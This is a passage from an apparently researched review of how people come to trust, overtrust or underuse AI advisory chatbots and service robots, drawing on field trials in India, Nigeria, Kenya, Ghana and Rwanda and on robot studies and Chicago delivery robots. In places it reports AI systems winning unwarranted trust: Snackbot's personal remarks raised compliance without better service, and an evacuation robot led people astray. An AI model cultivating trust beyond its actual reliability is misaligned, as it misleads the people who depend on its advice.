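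Workers checked the bot less often once it had passed their tests on familiar questions, although those tests were poor evidence of how it would handle harder ones. One worker relied on an unchecked answer after she swapped the vaccines for two babies, aged two and a half and three and a half months, in a crowded vaccination session. The bot told her that she could give the missed vaccines the following month. She relaxed, and told interviewers that she would otherwise have gone back to the children's homes repeatedly to check on them. The answer spared her those trips and perhaps a scolding, but if it was wrong, the visits might have revealed the harm.

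Only one of the 18 workers, the heaviest user, reported any answers that conflicted with what she believed. There were two, and she was wrong both times. One was the advice on iron tablets. The other listed helping victims of violence to get medical care, counselling and legal aid among her duties, but she thought her job covered only health.

Yet the bot gave its own answers to 1,348 clinical questions, and some of them must have been wrong. When field staff tested it before the launch, they marked 9 of 299 answers as inaccurate. At that rate, the workers would have received about 40 wrong answers, and at the two doctors' stricter rates, up to about 200. Some errors were probably trivial, and the interviews took place after two months, before all the answers had arrived. Even so, the workers seem to have missed nearly all the bot's mistakes while disputing two of its correct answers. When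 the bot asked whether an answer had helped, as it did after one answer in five, 95.7% of the replies were "yes".

### What the bot admitted and what it revealed

The bot replied "I don't know" to 264 clinical questions, or 16%. In testing, most of these replies came from translation and transcription errors that made the bot misunderstand the question. For example, the workers' title, ASHA, is also the Hindi word for hope, and the bot sometimes translated it as "hope" and found nothing relevant. Workers took the replies as a sign that the bot would either answer correctly or admit ignorance. They had some reason to, because the designers had set it to answer only when it was fairly confident.

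When the bot answered a spoken question with "I don't know", it included a transcript of what it had heard. This lowered some workers' confidence, and a few stopped using voice messages for critical questions. One of them preferred to ask her nurse-midwife which vaccine to give, because she feared the bot would mishear her and she would inject the wrong one. Her distrust was better founded than much of the trust in the bot, because she had seen a specific weakness and stopped relying on the bot where that weakness could hurt someone. The transcripts would have taught workers more if the bot had also included them with ordinary answers, since a misheard question is most dangerous when the bot answers it anyway.

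Accuracy could not reassure the workers who feared surveillance. One wanted to ask about domestic violence but did not, because she had doubts about the people who kept the records. The question would be "in the records", and a leak could hurt the woman's family.

### Human backup

When the bot could not answer a question, it waited for at least three nurse-midwives to reply, combined their answers by majority and sent the result to the worker. This rule was meant to protect workers from a single nurse-midwife's mistake. But questions received only 2.28 replies on average, so the bot reached a consensus on 19 of the 264 questions. Those 19 answers took an average of 59 hours to arrive, and by then most workers had found out some other way.

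The nurse-midwives had good reasons for not replying. The bot sent them 6,915 prompts, about 26 for every unanswered question, and nobody paid them for the extra work. Some found the questions silly. Others did not want a written record of what they did not know. They often lacked a detail they needed, such as whether a dose was for a mother or her newborn, and the system gave them no way to ask. One reasonably declined to say how long a pregnant woman could safely walk, because the answer depends on the pregnancy, but this left the worker who had asked without an answer.

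Users care about speed, though perhaps less than designers fear. *Maintaining User Trust Through Multistage Uncertainty Aware Inference* (Agrawal, Papanai and White, 2024) describes an app that counts the bollworms in a photograph of a pest trap and tells Indian cotton farmers whether to spray. If the small model on the phone gives an uncertain count, the app sends the photograph to a larger model, and if that count is uncertain too, to a human expert. In small trials, users were willing to wait up to 24 hours, less than half the time the nurse-midwives' answers took.

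Agrawal and colleagues treat the human expert as always right, which may be reasonable for counting insects but would not be for the nurse-midwives. One gave a deworming drug to a woman who was three months pregnant, though a health worker said it is usually given in the sixth month. A human backup can also make mistakes, and users need to know whose judgement they are getting.

### Nigeria: satisfied workers, unimpressed physicians

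A trial in Kano, northern Nigeria, compared health workers' opinion of an AI tool with the quality of their decisions. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covers 660 visits to two private clinics between January and May 2025. One of 21 community health workers examined each patient and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could then revise it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment. The physician later graded both versions of the plan, with random labels to hide which one was written after the AI's comments. A software error spoiled the labels at first, so the grading results come from later visits only.

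In response to the model's advice, the workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their orders for tests for 33%. After 95% of visits, they reported that the model had helped them provide better care, and 17 of the 19 who answered a final survey said they trusted its advice.

They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, yet 10 of 18 agreed in the final survey that it had made errors. They had to write an explanation to report an error during a visit. An operator who relied on those reports would have thought the model almost perfect. Residents who know about a crime face a similar burden when they consider calling the police.

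The physicians saw little improvement. They found something wrong with 64% of the original plans, and the model's advice reduced that by 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans that omitted a needed medicine fell slightly, by 2.5 points from 38%, and the share that omitted an instruction for the patient fell by 2.2 points from 41%. Revised plans also contained more useless tests, 10 per hundred patients instead of 8.

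Results were similar for laboratory tests for three common conditions. The advice led workers to order 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infections, with one positive result in each group. Workers also dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. This avoided unnecessary testing, since malaria was rare in the dry season. In the remaining case, the model had advised the worker to confirm malaria with a positive test before starting treatment, but the worker removed the test and kept the drug.

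To test whether workers could tell good advice from bad, Abaluck and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5, sort each suggestion by whether it would bring the plan closer to the physician's or move it further away. The average patient's plan received nearly four suggested changes, of which 53% would bring it closer, 35% would move it further away, and the rest would do neither. The table shows how often workers followed each kind of suggestion, calculated from the trial's average counts.

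| Subject of the suggestion | Followed if it pointed towards the physician's plan | Followed if it pointed away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Recorded symptoms and findings | 24% | 23% |
| All suggestions | 37% | 34% |

Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the workers did only slightly better than chance, which matches the overall figure in the bottom row. But workers could tell good suggestions from bad ones fairly well for prescriptions and advice to patients, which they handle every day, and hardly at all for laboratory tests. The overall figure is low partly because many good suggestions concerned the written record of symptoms, and workers usually ignored those. An operator could use such a breakdown to decide which advice to withhold, and in Kano the first candidates would be the suggestions about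 tests.

The physician's plan is an imperfect standard. Academic physicians who read the notes of 59 selected patients rated the AI-assisted plans much higher than the originals, and the share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw no clear difference. Much of the disagreement seems to concern high blood pressure, for which the model encouraged more care. The academics had more training and may have been right about the long-term risks, but they judged from the notes alone, without meeting the patients as the clinic physicians had.

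The workers also knew that a physician would treat every patient regardless of what they wrote. They might have been choosier about the advice if their prescriptions had determined the patients' treatment.

### Kenya: good advice, partly followed

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial of a tool called AI Consult in real consultations in Kenya. The tool was tested with clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. It used GPT-4o to read each patient's record as the officer wrote it, and showed a red alert when it classified something as wrong or harmful. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

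Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups of officers were spread unevenly across the clinics. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible range between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients, and conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because treatment failed for only about 20 in 1,000 patients without the tool. Preventing 13 of those failures would be a large improvement, and the trial was too small to show whether the tool achieves that.

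Experts who read 2,000 of the records rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as more appropriate when officers had the tool. Among the 826 patients who answered a survey, median satisfaction was the same with and without the tool. Patients never saw the tool and could not judge whether a diagnosis was sound, so their satisfaction would have been a poor measure of quality even if treatment had improved a good deal.

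Officers often followed sound advice only in part. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 alerts fell short of mostly safe and appropriate, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions involved sound advice.

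This looks like widespread underreliance, though the experts may have been too harsh. Like the academics in Nigeria, they worked from the records, and an officer who ignored an alert may have known that the patient could not afford the test or had already refused it.

### Advice for farmers

Farmers can test advice in ways that health workers often can't, because they see the crop afterwards. But the harvest comes months later and depends on rain, seed and pests as well as the advice. Most studies of farming chatbots so far have asked farmers for their opinions rather than checking the advice against the harvest.

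*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports on five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In a survey of more than 800 users, the services had an average "net promoter score" of about 60, compared with 46 for digital farm services worldwide. The score is the percentage of people who rate their likelihood of recommending a service at 9 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or less.

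That calculation doesn't take into account whether the advice was right. If 70% of farmers are delighted and 10% are unhappy, the score is 60, whether the service is correct 95% of the time or 60%. A farmer may recommend it because it is free, answers at once and speaks her language. In the same survey, a third of farmers found the information hard to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to struggle. Thirty percent of those surveyed had a degree or other higher qualification, so the average smallholder probably had more trouble than they did. Collis and colleagues note that studies of yields and incomes are still to come.

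Some errors would be obvious to any farmer. In Hindi, for example, one speech system transcribed "mushroom" as a word for mosquitoes and searched for the wrong thing. But nothing would alert a farmer to the wrong pesticide dose in an answer about the right crop.

*Kissan-Dost* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes how trust in a WhatsApp chatbot developed on two farms in Punjab, Pakistan. Soil sensors measured moisture, acidity and nutrients, and the chatbot turned the readings into advice. The pilot lasted 90 days, but its five participants had the chatbot for only 15 days at each farm. Participants at one farm used it from the start, while use at the other increased after its early recommendations proved accurate, which is a sound basis for trust.

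It is less clear what counted as accurate. At the first farm, the manager put off irrigation on the chatbot's advice, and the paper notes that the advice agreed with the moisture readings. But the chatbot had based its advice on those readings, so the two would have agreed even if the sensor was faulty. At the second farm, the chatbot warned that the soil under the spinach was too acidic and suggested lime or neem oil. The worker could afford neither and had not tried the advice, but he called it "solid and correct". Lime does make soil less acidic, but neem oil is a pesticide and there is no good reason to expect it to have that effect, so this part of the advice was probably wrong.

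Ali and colleagues also used four other language models to grade the chatbot's answers to 99 invented questions, and report that more than 90% were graded correct. They acknowledge that no agronomist verified these results.

In the survey in Kenya and Bihar, half of the farmers who had not acted on advice blamed unavailable supplies or lack of money. Someone who judged trust only by whether farmers followed the advice would have mistaken these obstacles for distrust.

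### An officer's check

*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pest advice service for farmers in Ghana. A farmer photographs a pest, a language model drafts advice using a database of approved pesticides, and a government extension officer from the area checks the draft before it reaches the farmer. The farmer can then call that officer from inside the app.

In a survey of 36 maize farmers, 34 agreed that knowing an officer had checked the report made them trust the advice more. Li and colleagues take this as proof that fully automated advice would lack credibility, but the survey can't show that because the farmers had only used a service with officers behind it. They were guessing at how the check affected their trust, and their answer was polite to the officers. In the same survey, 33 of the 36 also said they trusted the recommendations the app generated.

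The officers' checks did catch errors. At training workshops, officers reviewed 135 drafts, accepted 116 and made substantive corrections to 19. Sixteen of the corrections involved the choice or dose of pesticide, where a mistake can ruin a crop or poison someone. In a separate survey, 14 of the 30 officers agreed that they had noticed the AI making mistakes. That is the share of officers who noticed mistakes, although the paper describes it as mistakes in nearly half of cases. The workshop corrections are a better guide to how often drafts were wrong.

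So an officer's approval was some evidence that the advice was sound, at least in a workshop where officers had time to read. The system can also reuse advice that an officer approved for an earlier report of the same pest on the same crop at the same growth stage. This saves officers time, and in a simulation it covered 60% of reports. But a farmer who sees that an officer has verified the advice will probably assume that the officer looked at her report.

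### Trust borrowed from a peer, a charity or a government

Many people first encounter a chatbot through someone they know. Two women in a Rajasthan village feared that a contraceptive injection would make them permanently infertile. Their health worker asked the chatbot, which replied that irregular periods were a temporary side effect and that the injection did not cause infertility. She showed them the answer on her phone, and both came for the injection the next morning.

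The women had no way to judge the bot, so they relied on the worker, which put her reputation at risk. The bot's answer was correct but incomplete. Fertility can take many months to return after the last dose, and a woman who had heard only that there was no problem might conclude that the worker had misled her. The bot's developers would probably never hear about it, but the worker would meet the woman every week.

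*Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, by Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026), examines this risk in a service that depends on personal trust. The researchers worked with an organisation in New Jersey whose "peer specialists" have recovered from mental illness or addiction and help others to do the same. In workshops that used comic strips, 16 specialists and 10 of the people they serve discussed a proposed AI system that would recommend resources during their meetings. Participants feared that generic suggestions would not fit local circumstances, that the system could disturb the trust between specialists and the people they serve, and that it would gradually displace the authority of lived experience.

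Nobody in the workshops had used the system in practice, so these are informed predictions, though plausible ones. A homeless client listens to a specialist because of the specialist's own experience. If she passes on the address of a shelter that closed last year, the client may stop believing her on other matters. She can limit the damage by calling the shelter first and by saying that the suggestion came from the computer, which also teaches the client something about how reliable the computer is.

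A charity's name can lead people to ask its chatbot about subjects the charity knows little about. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in extreme poverty, offered a chatbot built on ChatGPT to 832 people in rural Rwanda, alongside one-time payments of about $1,000. GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* describes the messages they sent between November 2025 and April 2026. The staff expected and received questions about the programme, spending plans and business, but people soon also wrote about their marriages and their sick children. One parent asked why a child coughed at night. These more personal messages often came late at night, when every other service was closed.

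In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the recipients had strong evidence of the charity's benevolence and of its ability to deliver money, but neither is evidence that its chatbot can diagnose a cough. The charity found the model's Kinyarwanda unreliable, and the model's answers about local markets and services were less useful in more remote villages. Recipients were much less likely to discover a wrong explanation of a cough than a wrong market price, which they could check themselves.

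Some people may have had doubts about the chatbot, since one asked, "Who are you that you answer me?" GiveDirectly reports very positive feedback, but people who have just received $1,000 from an organisation are unlikely to criticise its other services. GiveDirectly plans to test whether a chatbot makes cash more effective, but it has not yet measured any outcomes.

GiveDirectly's staff monitor messages for signs of danger, and the chatbot refers people with worrying questions to a call centre. This protects people who write about suicide or violence, but it also means that a human may read a woman's questions about her marriage. The possibility of a human reader kept a health worker in Rajasthan from asking about domestic violence. GiveDirectly obtains consent at enrolment and removes identities before analysis, but people who consent on the day the money is discussed may not remember doing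 so months later.

A government's name can also lead people to overlook a chatbot's mistakes, and it can affect even more people. GOV.UK Chat answers questions using guidance from the British government's website. In January 2024 the Government Digital Service, which runs the site, published the findings of its first pilot. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but the answers were less accurate than the service expects of GOV.UK. Some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK brand. The pilot had no unbranded version for comparison, so it could not show how many extra errors people accepted because of the brand.

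In the experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues, an official name made health workers more careful, but they knew the guidelines from their training. Someone who asks a government chatbot about an unfamiliar tax has no such training, and neither did the business owners who used New York's MyCity chatbot, which gave wrong legal advice under the city's name. GOV.UK users can check the chatbot's answers against the published guidance, but many people use a chatbot because they don't want to read the guidance.

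### Who vouches and who answers

The deployments differ in what users could check, and in whether those who vouched for the system also dealt with its failures.

| Deployment | What users could check | Who vouched for the system | Who dealt with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers, Rajasthan | Familiar facts, handbook entries | The charity Khushi Baby and the state health ministry | Nurse-midwives, rarely in time |
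| Health workers, Kano | Advice that matched their training | The clinics and the researchers | A physician, for every patient |
| Clinical officers, Nairobi area | Alerts, against the patient in front of them | The clinic network | The officer treating the patient |
| Maize farmers, Ghana | The pest, and later the crop | A local extension officer | The same officer, by phone |
| Cash recipients, Rwanda | Local prices, some family matters | The charity that gave them money | A call centre, for serious cases |

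Ghana's arrangement is the most promising because the officer who approves the advice lives with its consequences, and the farmer has the number to call. The officer also has what Hardin called an encapsulated interest in the farmer's welfare, because the two will deal with each other again next season. In Rajasthan, by contrast, the ministry lent its name, the charity ran the bot and the nurse-midwives were supposed to fill the gaps. A wrong dosage could have damaged trust in all three, and the nurse-midwives, who had the least control over the bot, would have been the easiest to blame.

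The physician in Kano offered patients better protection than anyone else in the table, but a clinic with a physician for every patient has little need of the tool. In the Kenyan trial, which is closer to ordinary practice, the officer remained responsible and could accept, change or disregard the advice. This arrangement is reasonable as long as officers judge the advice for themselves. They usually followed red alerts only in part, which suggests that they did not simply defer to the tool, even if the experts disagreed with most of their decisions.

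It is uncertain whether the Ghanaian check will last a full season. Officers there support an average of 1,481 farmers each, although a few officers with far more farmers raise that average. If each farmer sends four reports a season and a careful check takes five minutes, an officer with 1,481 farmers would need almost 500 hours, or about 12 weeks of full-time work. Reusing approved advice would reduce the load, but a tired officer could also approve drafts without reading them, and the farmer would see the same mark of approval as on a checked draft.

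The operator could detect this from records it already keeps. Officers corrected 14% of drafts in the workshops. If that share falls to 1% during the season, either the drafts have become much better or the officers have stopped reading them. A second officer could find out which by reviewing 100 approved drafts without knowing the first officer's decision.

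## Service robots in workplaces, streets and homes

A service robot does physical work around people, such as carrying linen through a hospital or food along a pavement. It takes up space that other people need, so it affects colleagues, visitors and pedestrians who never chose to use it. Anyone can see some of its failures, such as getting stuck in a doorway, whereas a chatbot's wrong dosage looks just like a right one. Faults in the robot's software are much harder to notice. A care robot whose clock has drifted could announce a pill at the wrong hour while moving and speaking normally.

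### An office and a hospital

The best-known long-term studies are dated, since their robots followed fixed scripts written years before today's language models. They are still useful because researchers watched the same people deal with the same robot for months.

Snackbot was a wheeled robot, about chest height, that delivered free snacks in an office building at Carnegie Mellon University in 2011. Lee, Forlizzi and colleagues studied 21 people who each used it for up to two months (*Personalization in HRI*, 2012). On the first few visits, the robot made small talk with everyone about topics such as the weather or the local baseball team. After that, it also talked to nine of them about their own history with it, for example by mentioning how often they had ordered a favourite snack or apologising for the number of times it had broken down in front of them.

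Late in the study, the robot made three unusual requests: that people suggest stops for a tour of the building, do a neck stretch, and swap the snack they had ordered for a "mystery snack". Those who had heard the personal remarks cooperated more, by nearly a standard deviation on average, and told the robot more about themselves. But they were no more satisfied with the service (6.05 out of 7, against 6.22 in the other group). The robot broke down about as often for both groups.

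The remarks made people more willing to do what the robot asked, even though it worked no better. This looks like manipulated trust, but a full test would need a second robot that broke down more often. A neck stretch also carries little risk. The apology told people accurately how often the robot had failed, which might keep their expectations realistic. We can't tell from the study whether it did, because the same people also heard all the other personal remarks.

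The evidence is also weaker than a sample of 21 people would suggest. Because neighbours could overhear the robot, the researchers assigned its two versions by hallway rather than by person, and there were only ten hallways. A hidden operator chose the robot's lines and opened doors for it, but no participant believed that a person was talking to them through it, so some of the skill they saw in the robot was the operator's.

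The robot's snack deliveries affected other employees as well as the person who had ordered. *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2012) describes employees who became more polite, protected the robot or envied the attention it gave to others.

A robot can also suit one group of staff much better than another. *Robots in Organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) studied a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post about the research, quotes a worker on the postnatal ward who called it "my buddy". Staff on the cancer ward found it extremely annoying, and the robot could not tell whether it had arrived at a good time. According to Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, emergencies were rarer on the postnatal ward, and someone was always free to load the linen.

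Both wards may have judged the robot correctly. A robot that demands attention during an emergency is unreliable in that setting, however well it navigates. But nobody assigned the robot to wards at random, so differences between the staff may also have affected their judgments.

### After the novelty

*A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2017) reports a six-month study of people who kept Karotz, a small rabbit-shaped robot, at home. It read out news, weather forecasts and reminders. The researchers interviewed 21 people before the robot arrived, 13 after two months and only 7 after six months. The novelty took about two months to wear off, so a two-week trial would have measured mostly curiosity. Even at two months, most people had not yet settled into regular use.

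The interviews were part of a larger study that placed 70 robots in homes. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016), in *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, report that users' ratings fell at first and rose later. They link the rise to the "mere-exposure effect", in which people come to like something more as it becomes familiar. If that is the cause, the higher ratings are weak evidence that the robot worked well, because users would become familiar with a faulty robot too.

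People dropping out could produce the same rise. Suppose 14 people rate a robot 3 out of 7 and another 7 rate it 6, for an average of 4. If the 14 drop out, the average rises to 6 without anyone changing their mind. De Graaf and colleagues noticed something like this in their interviews, where the people who remained after two months were more positive because those who had rejected the robot had left.

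Falling use doesn't always mean people have lost trust. The University of Amsterdam (2022) describes research in which most children given a home robot had stopped using it after two weeks, or used it only every few weeks. The main reasons were competition from other toys and a lack of motivation, and the decline did not seem to be due to novelty wearing off. In a study of 46 children, Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks found that children stayed interested in a robot for longer when it remembered earlier sessions, but interest, like satisfaction, doesn't measure reliability.

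Interviews also become less informative as people get used to a robot. In *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009) gave robot vacuum cleaners to 30 households and made 149 home visits over six months. They needed special methods to uncover routines that people no longer noticed. Similarly, someone who has relied on a reminder robot for six months may not remember when she last checked its reminders against the pill bottle's label.

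Some recent work with older people still relies on short, supervised sessions. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) tested a robot that leads mental exercises, first in two senior centres and then with people who had dementia. The dementia sessions lasted 5 to 30 minutes, with trained researchers and care staff in the room. Because staff could quickly restart the robot, it is hard to know how well it would work without them.

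*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends that teams keep a log of errors in long deployments, such as missed dockings and lost network connections, and of how long the robot takes to recover. It also recommends measuring how many alerts carers must handle. Families could use such a log to judge a robot's reliability separately from its charm.

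Users can check some of a robot's privacy protections more easily than others. *Beyond Companionship* (2025) proposes robotic pets that older people and their relatives would use to keep in touch. Because a relative could move the pet remotely, the paper argues that the older person needs immediate control over access, including the power to refuse. The older person could test that control by refusing a call and seeing whether the pet stayed still, but would find it much harder to learn whether anyone had kept a recording.

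### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known evidence that people can trust robots too much comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. For half of the 26 people in the main comparison, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice on the way. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building, and all 26 followed it instead of leaving by the marked exit they had come in through.

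Georgia Tech's account of the research, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, says that 42 volunteers took part. Even those who had seen the robot stop and heard an experimenter say it had broken down followed it. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and some still followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The experiment shows that people may follow a robot in an emergency minutes after seeing it fail at a similar task. It doesn't show that the failure made no difference, since even if all 13 people follow a faulty robot, the true share who would do so could be as low as 79%. Following it was not clearly foolish, because there was smoke in the hallway they had come through. The dark room is better evidence of overreliance. Participants also knew that they were in a university study, so their trust in the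 robot may have been borrowed from their trust in the researchers to keep them safe.

A virtual evacuation, in which participants could not smell smoke, gave different results. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports that 75% of participants followed a robot all the way to an exit. An earlier mistake by the robot reduced this to 60%, and a crowd running the other way reduced it to 45%. With both, fewer than 12% followed. The mistake therefore lowered the share who followed by about twice as many percentage points when a crowd was ignoring the robot. In a community, seeing neighbours reject a system may also make people take its past errors more seriously, even if the neighbours are wrong.

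Wagner accepts that simulation findings may not hold in a real emergency, and says his group had mixed results when it tried to confirm its own findings with physical robots. He also describes another team's physical experiment, in which only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot. People's willingness to follow a robot seems to depend heavily on the details of the situation.

Wagner recommends that evacuation robots act with authority, because people often delay leaving a burning building. But authority also makes a robot's errors more dangerous, since people would be just as likely to follow a commanding robot whose outdated map led them to a blocked exit. Wagner also argues that nobody should deploy such a robot until its developer has shown that it will do no harm.

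### Letting a robot through the door

Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, put a small wheeled robot outside two locked Harvard dormitories and had it ask passers-by to let it in. A hidden operator controlled it. Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers follow them in, and students had just received an email about thieves who did this. In some trials the robot carried a clear box of cookies with the logo of Robot Grub, a delivery company the researchers had invented.

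| Who met the robot | Let in the plain robot | Let in the robot with cookies |
|---|---|---|
| People on their own | 3 of 16 (19%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |
| Groups | 10 of 14 (71%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The cookies and logo raised the share of lone students who let the robot in by 57 percentage points, but did not make it safer. A thief could have used the same disguise, so if the students trusted the robot at all, their trust was manipulated. The robot's label seems to have mattered in the staged fire too, where several participants said they followed the robot partly because of its illuminated sign.

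Being in a group did not make students more careful. One group asked the robot whether it had a swipe card, got no answer and let it in anyway. Booth and colleagues suggest that people in groups may have suppressed their doubts or felt reassured by each other's presence.

The researchers count every case in which the robot got in as overtrust, which is too broad. One student let it in only to share a video of it, and others may have been polite or amused. The study also didn't test whether people would let in a human stranger. Booth and colleagues cite a US government test in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts, so people can be careless about letting in humans too.

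In the most alarming result, people mentioned a bomb in 15 trials, and in 13 of those they had let the robot in or out. But the interviewers asked people who had helped the robot what concerns they had felt, and asked people who had refused why they did so. Asking about concerns prompts people to list more fears, including some that may have occurred to them only afterwards.

### People who never chose the robot

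A student could leave the robot outside, but a pedestrian who meets one on a narrow pavement has to deal with it, even though nobody asked whether she was willing to depend on it. Customers in Chicago can opt out of robot delivery when they order food, according to Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026), but people walking past the robots have no such option.

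Chicago's city council approved a trial of delivery robots in 2022. Coco Robotics began operating there in late 2024 and Serve Robotics in September 2025, and by March 2026 the two companies had about 100 robots in the city. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) reports that more than 2,350 people had signed a petition against the programme by 8 December 2025, and that over 350 had reported incidents. The signatories asked the city to pause the trial until it had published findings on safety and disabled access, held a public hearing and set clear rules.

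Petitioners also raised privacy objections, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Chicago residents push to pause delivery robot pilot*. CBS News reports that Serve's robots carry cameras and that both companies review video when someone reports a safety problem. This footage can help settle complaints, but it can also show people who never agreed to be filmed. Security robots would probably provoke stronger privacy objections, since their job is to watch people.

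Neither side's figures are enough to show how safe the robots are. Reports sent to a campaign come mostly from people who already object. Earlier trials in four US cities and counties had no reported pedestrian safety incidents in more than 3,000 trips, according to the Knight Foundation's *New report outlines roadmap for cities to deploy autonomous delivery technology*. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate of one incident per thousand trips. At that rate, 100 robots each making ten trips a day would have one incident a day. The robots also often had trouble where pavements were blocked or broken, and a robot that stops there is hardest on people in wheelchairs, who can't step around it.

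Consultation affected where the robots could go. Daniel La Spata, alderman of Chicago's 1st Ward, held a public meeting in February 2026 and surveyed residents about a proposed expansion. The Chicago Sun-Times (2026) reports that 83.7% of those who replied strongly disagreed with the plan. La Spata refused the expansion but left the existing service in place. Briefly's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry* reports roughly 500 replies, or about one for every hundred people in an average Chicago ward, and opponents were probably more likely to reply.

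The survey showed what those residents wanted, but not whether being consulted made anyone trust the robots or their operators more. Because part of the ward already had robots, the survey could also have tested whether people get used to them. If seeing the robots at work reassures people, residents of that part should have objected less than the others.

Robots from both companies later hit glass bus shelters. ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage* reports that both companies offered to pay for repairs. Serve also began to change how its robots behave near shelters, according to the GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*. A few months later, a runner filmed a cluster of Coco robots blocking a pavement. Coco apologised and blamed a deployment error that had rerouted several robots at once, according to ABC7 Los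 Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Changing the robots' behaviour can earn more warranted trust than an apology, because residents can see for themselves whether robots stop hitting bus shelters.

Each Serve robot has a name and headlights that look like eyes, according to Government Technology, but these friendly features don't help a blind pedestrian know which way it will turn. In Britain, four in five people think delivery robots could cause problems for blind and disabled pedestrians, according to *My pavements are not for sale* by the walking charity Living Streets. The charity is campaigning against the robots, so its figure warrants some caution.

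Researchers have done few field studies of robots on busy pavements. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) notes that much of the research has used online surveys, YouTube videos and experiments. One field study, *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), tested a "peephole" on a university campus that invited passers-by to help a robot with something it was uncertain about. Those who helped felt empowered and grew fonder of the robot. People learn about the robot's limits from seeing what it is uncertain about, rather than from growing fond of it. Most of the passers-by were students who could walk on, and someone whose way home is blocked may be less pleased to be asked for help.

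### Which findings would hold for software

A robot is physically predictable if people nearby can tell where it will move and when it will stop. Most of the complaints about blocked pavements and collisions concern this predictability, which also matters for robotaxis. People can judge much of it by watching the robot, but they can't judge a chatbot's answers that way, so the chatbot's operator has to publish its errors.

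Researchers can isolate the effect of a robot's body by keeping the words the same. *Likable or Intelligent?* (2025), a study of health monitoring with 23 older people, used identical dialogues for Pepper, a humanoid robot, and an on-screen character, and measured how people perceived each with a questionnaire. To find out whether a body makes people more likely to accept mistakes, researchers would also have to have both give the same wrong advice and count how often people followed it.

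Several of the other findings don't depend on the robot having a body. Like Snackbot, a chatbot that remembers a user's earlier questions could win her cooperation without giving better answers, and a ministry's logo could have the same effect as the box of cookies. Software can also interrupt people at bad times. The nurse-midwives in Rajasthan, who received thousands of chatbot prompts on top of their normal work, had much the same problem as the cancer ward's staff. The staged-fire result is harder to apply to software because people had to decide quickly, in smoke. A health worker with a bleeding patient might also defer to a confident chatbot, but the experiment can't show that.

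Software also affects people who didn't choose to use it. A pregnant woman doesn't choose the chatbot her health worker consults, and she may never find out that the advice came from one, whereas a pedestrian can at least see a robot and complain to her alderman.

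## Case reports of public failures and how operators responded

News reports, audits and regulators' findings on an AI system's public failure show how its operator behaves under pressure. They record how long the operator took to tell the people affected and whether anyone stopped the system, and few experiments examine either.

But the cases are a biased sample, because people know only about the ones that became news. Suppose 100 operators each hide a serious failure, and journalists expose ten of them, all of whom lose their contracts. Anyone following the news would conclude that hiding a failure never works, although the other 90 operators were never exposed. Failures that an operator corrects within a day may also go unreported.

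### New York's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to explain its rules to business owners. It was part of MyCity, a project to bring the city's services together online. According to a transcript from the New York City Mayor's Office (2023), the city promised at the launch to put security, transparency and responsibility first.

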